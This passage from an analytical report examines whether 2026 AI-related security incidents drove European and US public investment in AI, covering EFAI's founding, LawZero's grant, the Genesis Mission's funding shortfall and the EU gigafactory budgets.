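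At the Paris meeting where governments launched EFAI, President Macron said that Europeans "want to win this race" with the United States and China (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, said that both countries had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous. The Polish newspaper Super Express also describes technological independence as an aim of EFAI. The laboratory's planned research topics also suggest a focus on competition and independence, since none is specifically about controlling AI agents.

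EFAI's timing also gives some reason to doubt that the incidents led to its creation. If they had, seven governments and at least two large companies would have had less than five months to agree on a legal structure, a budget and an advisory committee. That is possible, but talks probably began earlier. A draft from the spring of 2026 would show that the incidents did not start the project, although they might still have sped it up.

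So far, it seems that the shared hazard has led mostly to testing agreements and diplomacy, while rivalry and fear of dependence have motivated most of the plans for computers and laboratories. LawZero is the main exception. This resembles the response to COVID-19, when governments shared knowledge fairly freely but built and bought for themselves.

Comparing the months before and after July gives the weak form little support. The US-Japan partnership, the largest joint government commitment on this list, came about five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The five months after the attack brought LawZero's roughly US$200 million and the public computing time for EFAI, which might be worth €1 billion if the governments provide it. The totals for the two periods are similar, and with only three programmes, adding or removing one would change the result.

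The comparison is also harder to interpret because some announcements would have fallen in these months anyway. The UN General Assembly meets every September, and the conference where LawZero announced its grant is held every autumn. AI systems were also improving throughout the year, which gave governments reasons to act that were unrelated to break-ins.

The strong form of the claim is no easier to test on this evidence. Governments started the Genesis Mission, the gigafactories and the Japanese partnership before the incidents, but competition with China and the United States was already intense. A defender of the claim could call that competition acute pressure, or could argue that none of these programmes is large enough to count as a mobilisation, and the budgets support the second argument.

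It is also early. Congress took about eight months after the oil embargo of October 1973 to pass its special appropriation for energy research. The same delay from July 2026 would run until March 2027.

### Pledges and spending

Several of the largest figures are plans that depend on later decisions. The gigafactories are the clearest example. The EU speaks of €30 billion, and the maximum public grants for the seven centres add up to a third of that:

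4 × €1bn + 3 × €2bn = €10bn

The EU and national governments would each pay half of the public share of a gigafactory's cost. Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion was available in late November, and construction had not begun, according to Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The public share covers only the chips, so companies would have to pay for buildings, networks, staff and electricity. Industry experts doubt that enough companies will rent computing power to train their own models. They estimate that training accounts for about 30 per cent of demand, but the rules require a gigafactory to reserve half its capacity for it.

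The Genesis Mission depends on Congress for funding. The White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's office for AI and quantum technology, but both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Gil, an Energy Department official, said the mission was "limited by funding" a year after an executive order launched it.

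Companies have filled part of the gap by donating AI tools and computing credits. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports contributions from Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. These credits are useful to scientists, but their face value can exceed what they cost the donor, because a company with spare capacity gives up little by lending it. Researchers may also become used to one company's products. Credits also can't be used for salaries, so a programme that relies on them still needs public money for staff.

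EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin in November and agreed to return to it on 5 February 2027. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, von der Leyen estimated that technological independence would need at least €500 billion in investment and promised to propose how to finance it. EFAI plans to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Before then, its founders have to appoint a director, create both legal bodies and reserve the computing time. The remaining €4 billion for the gigafactories depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments are still negotiating.
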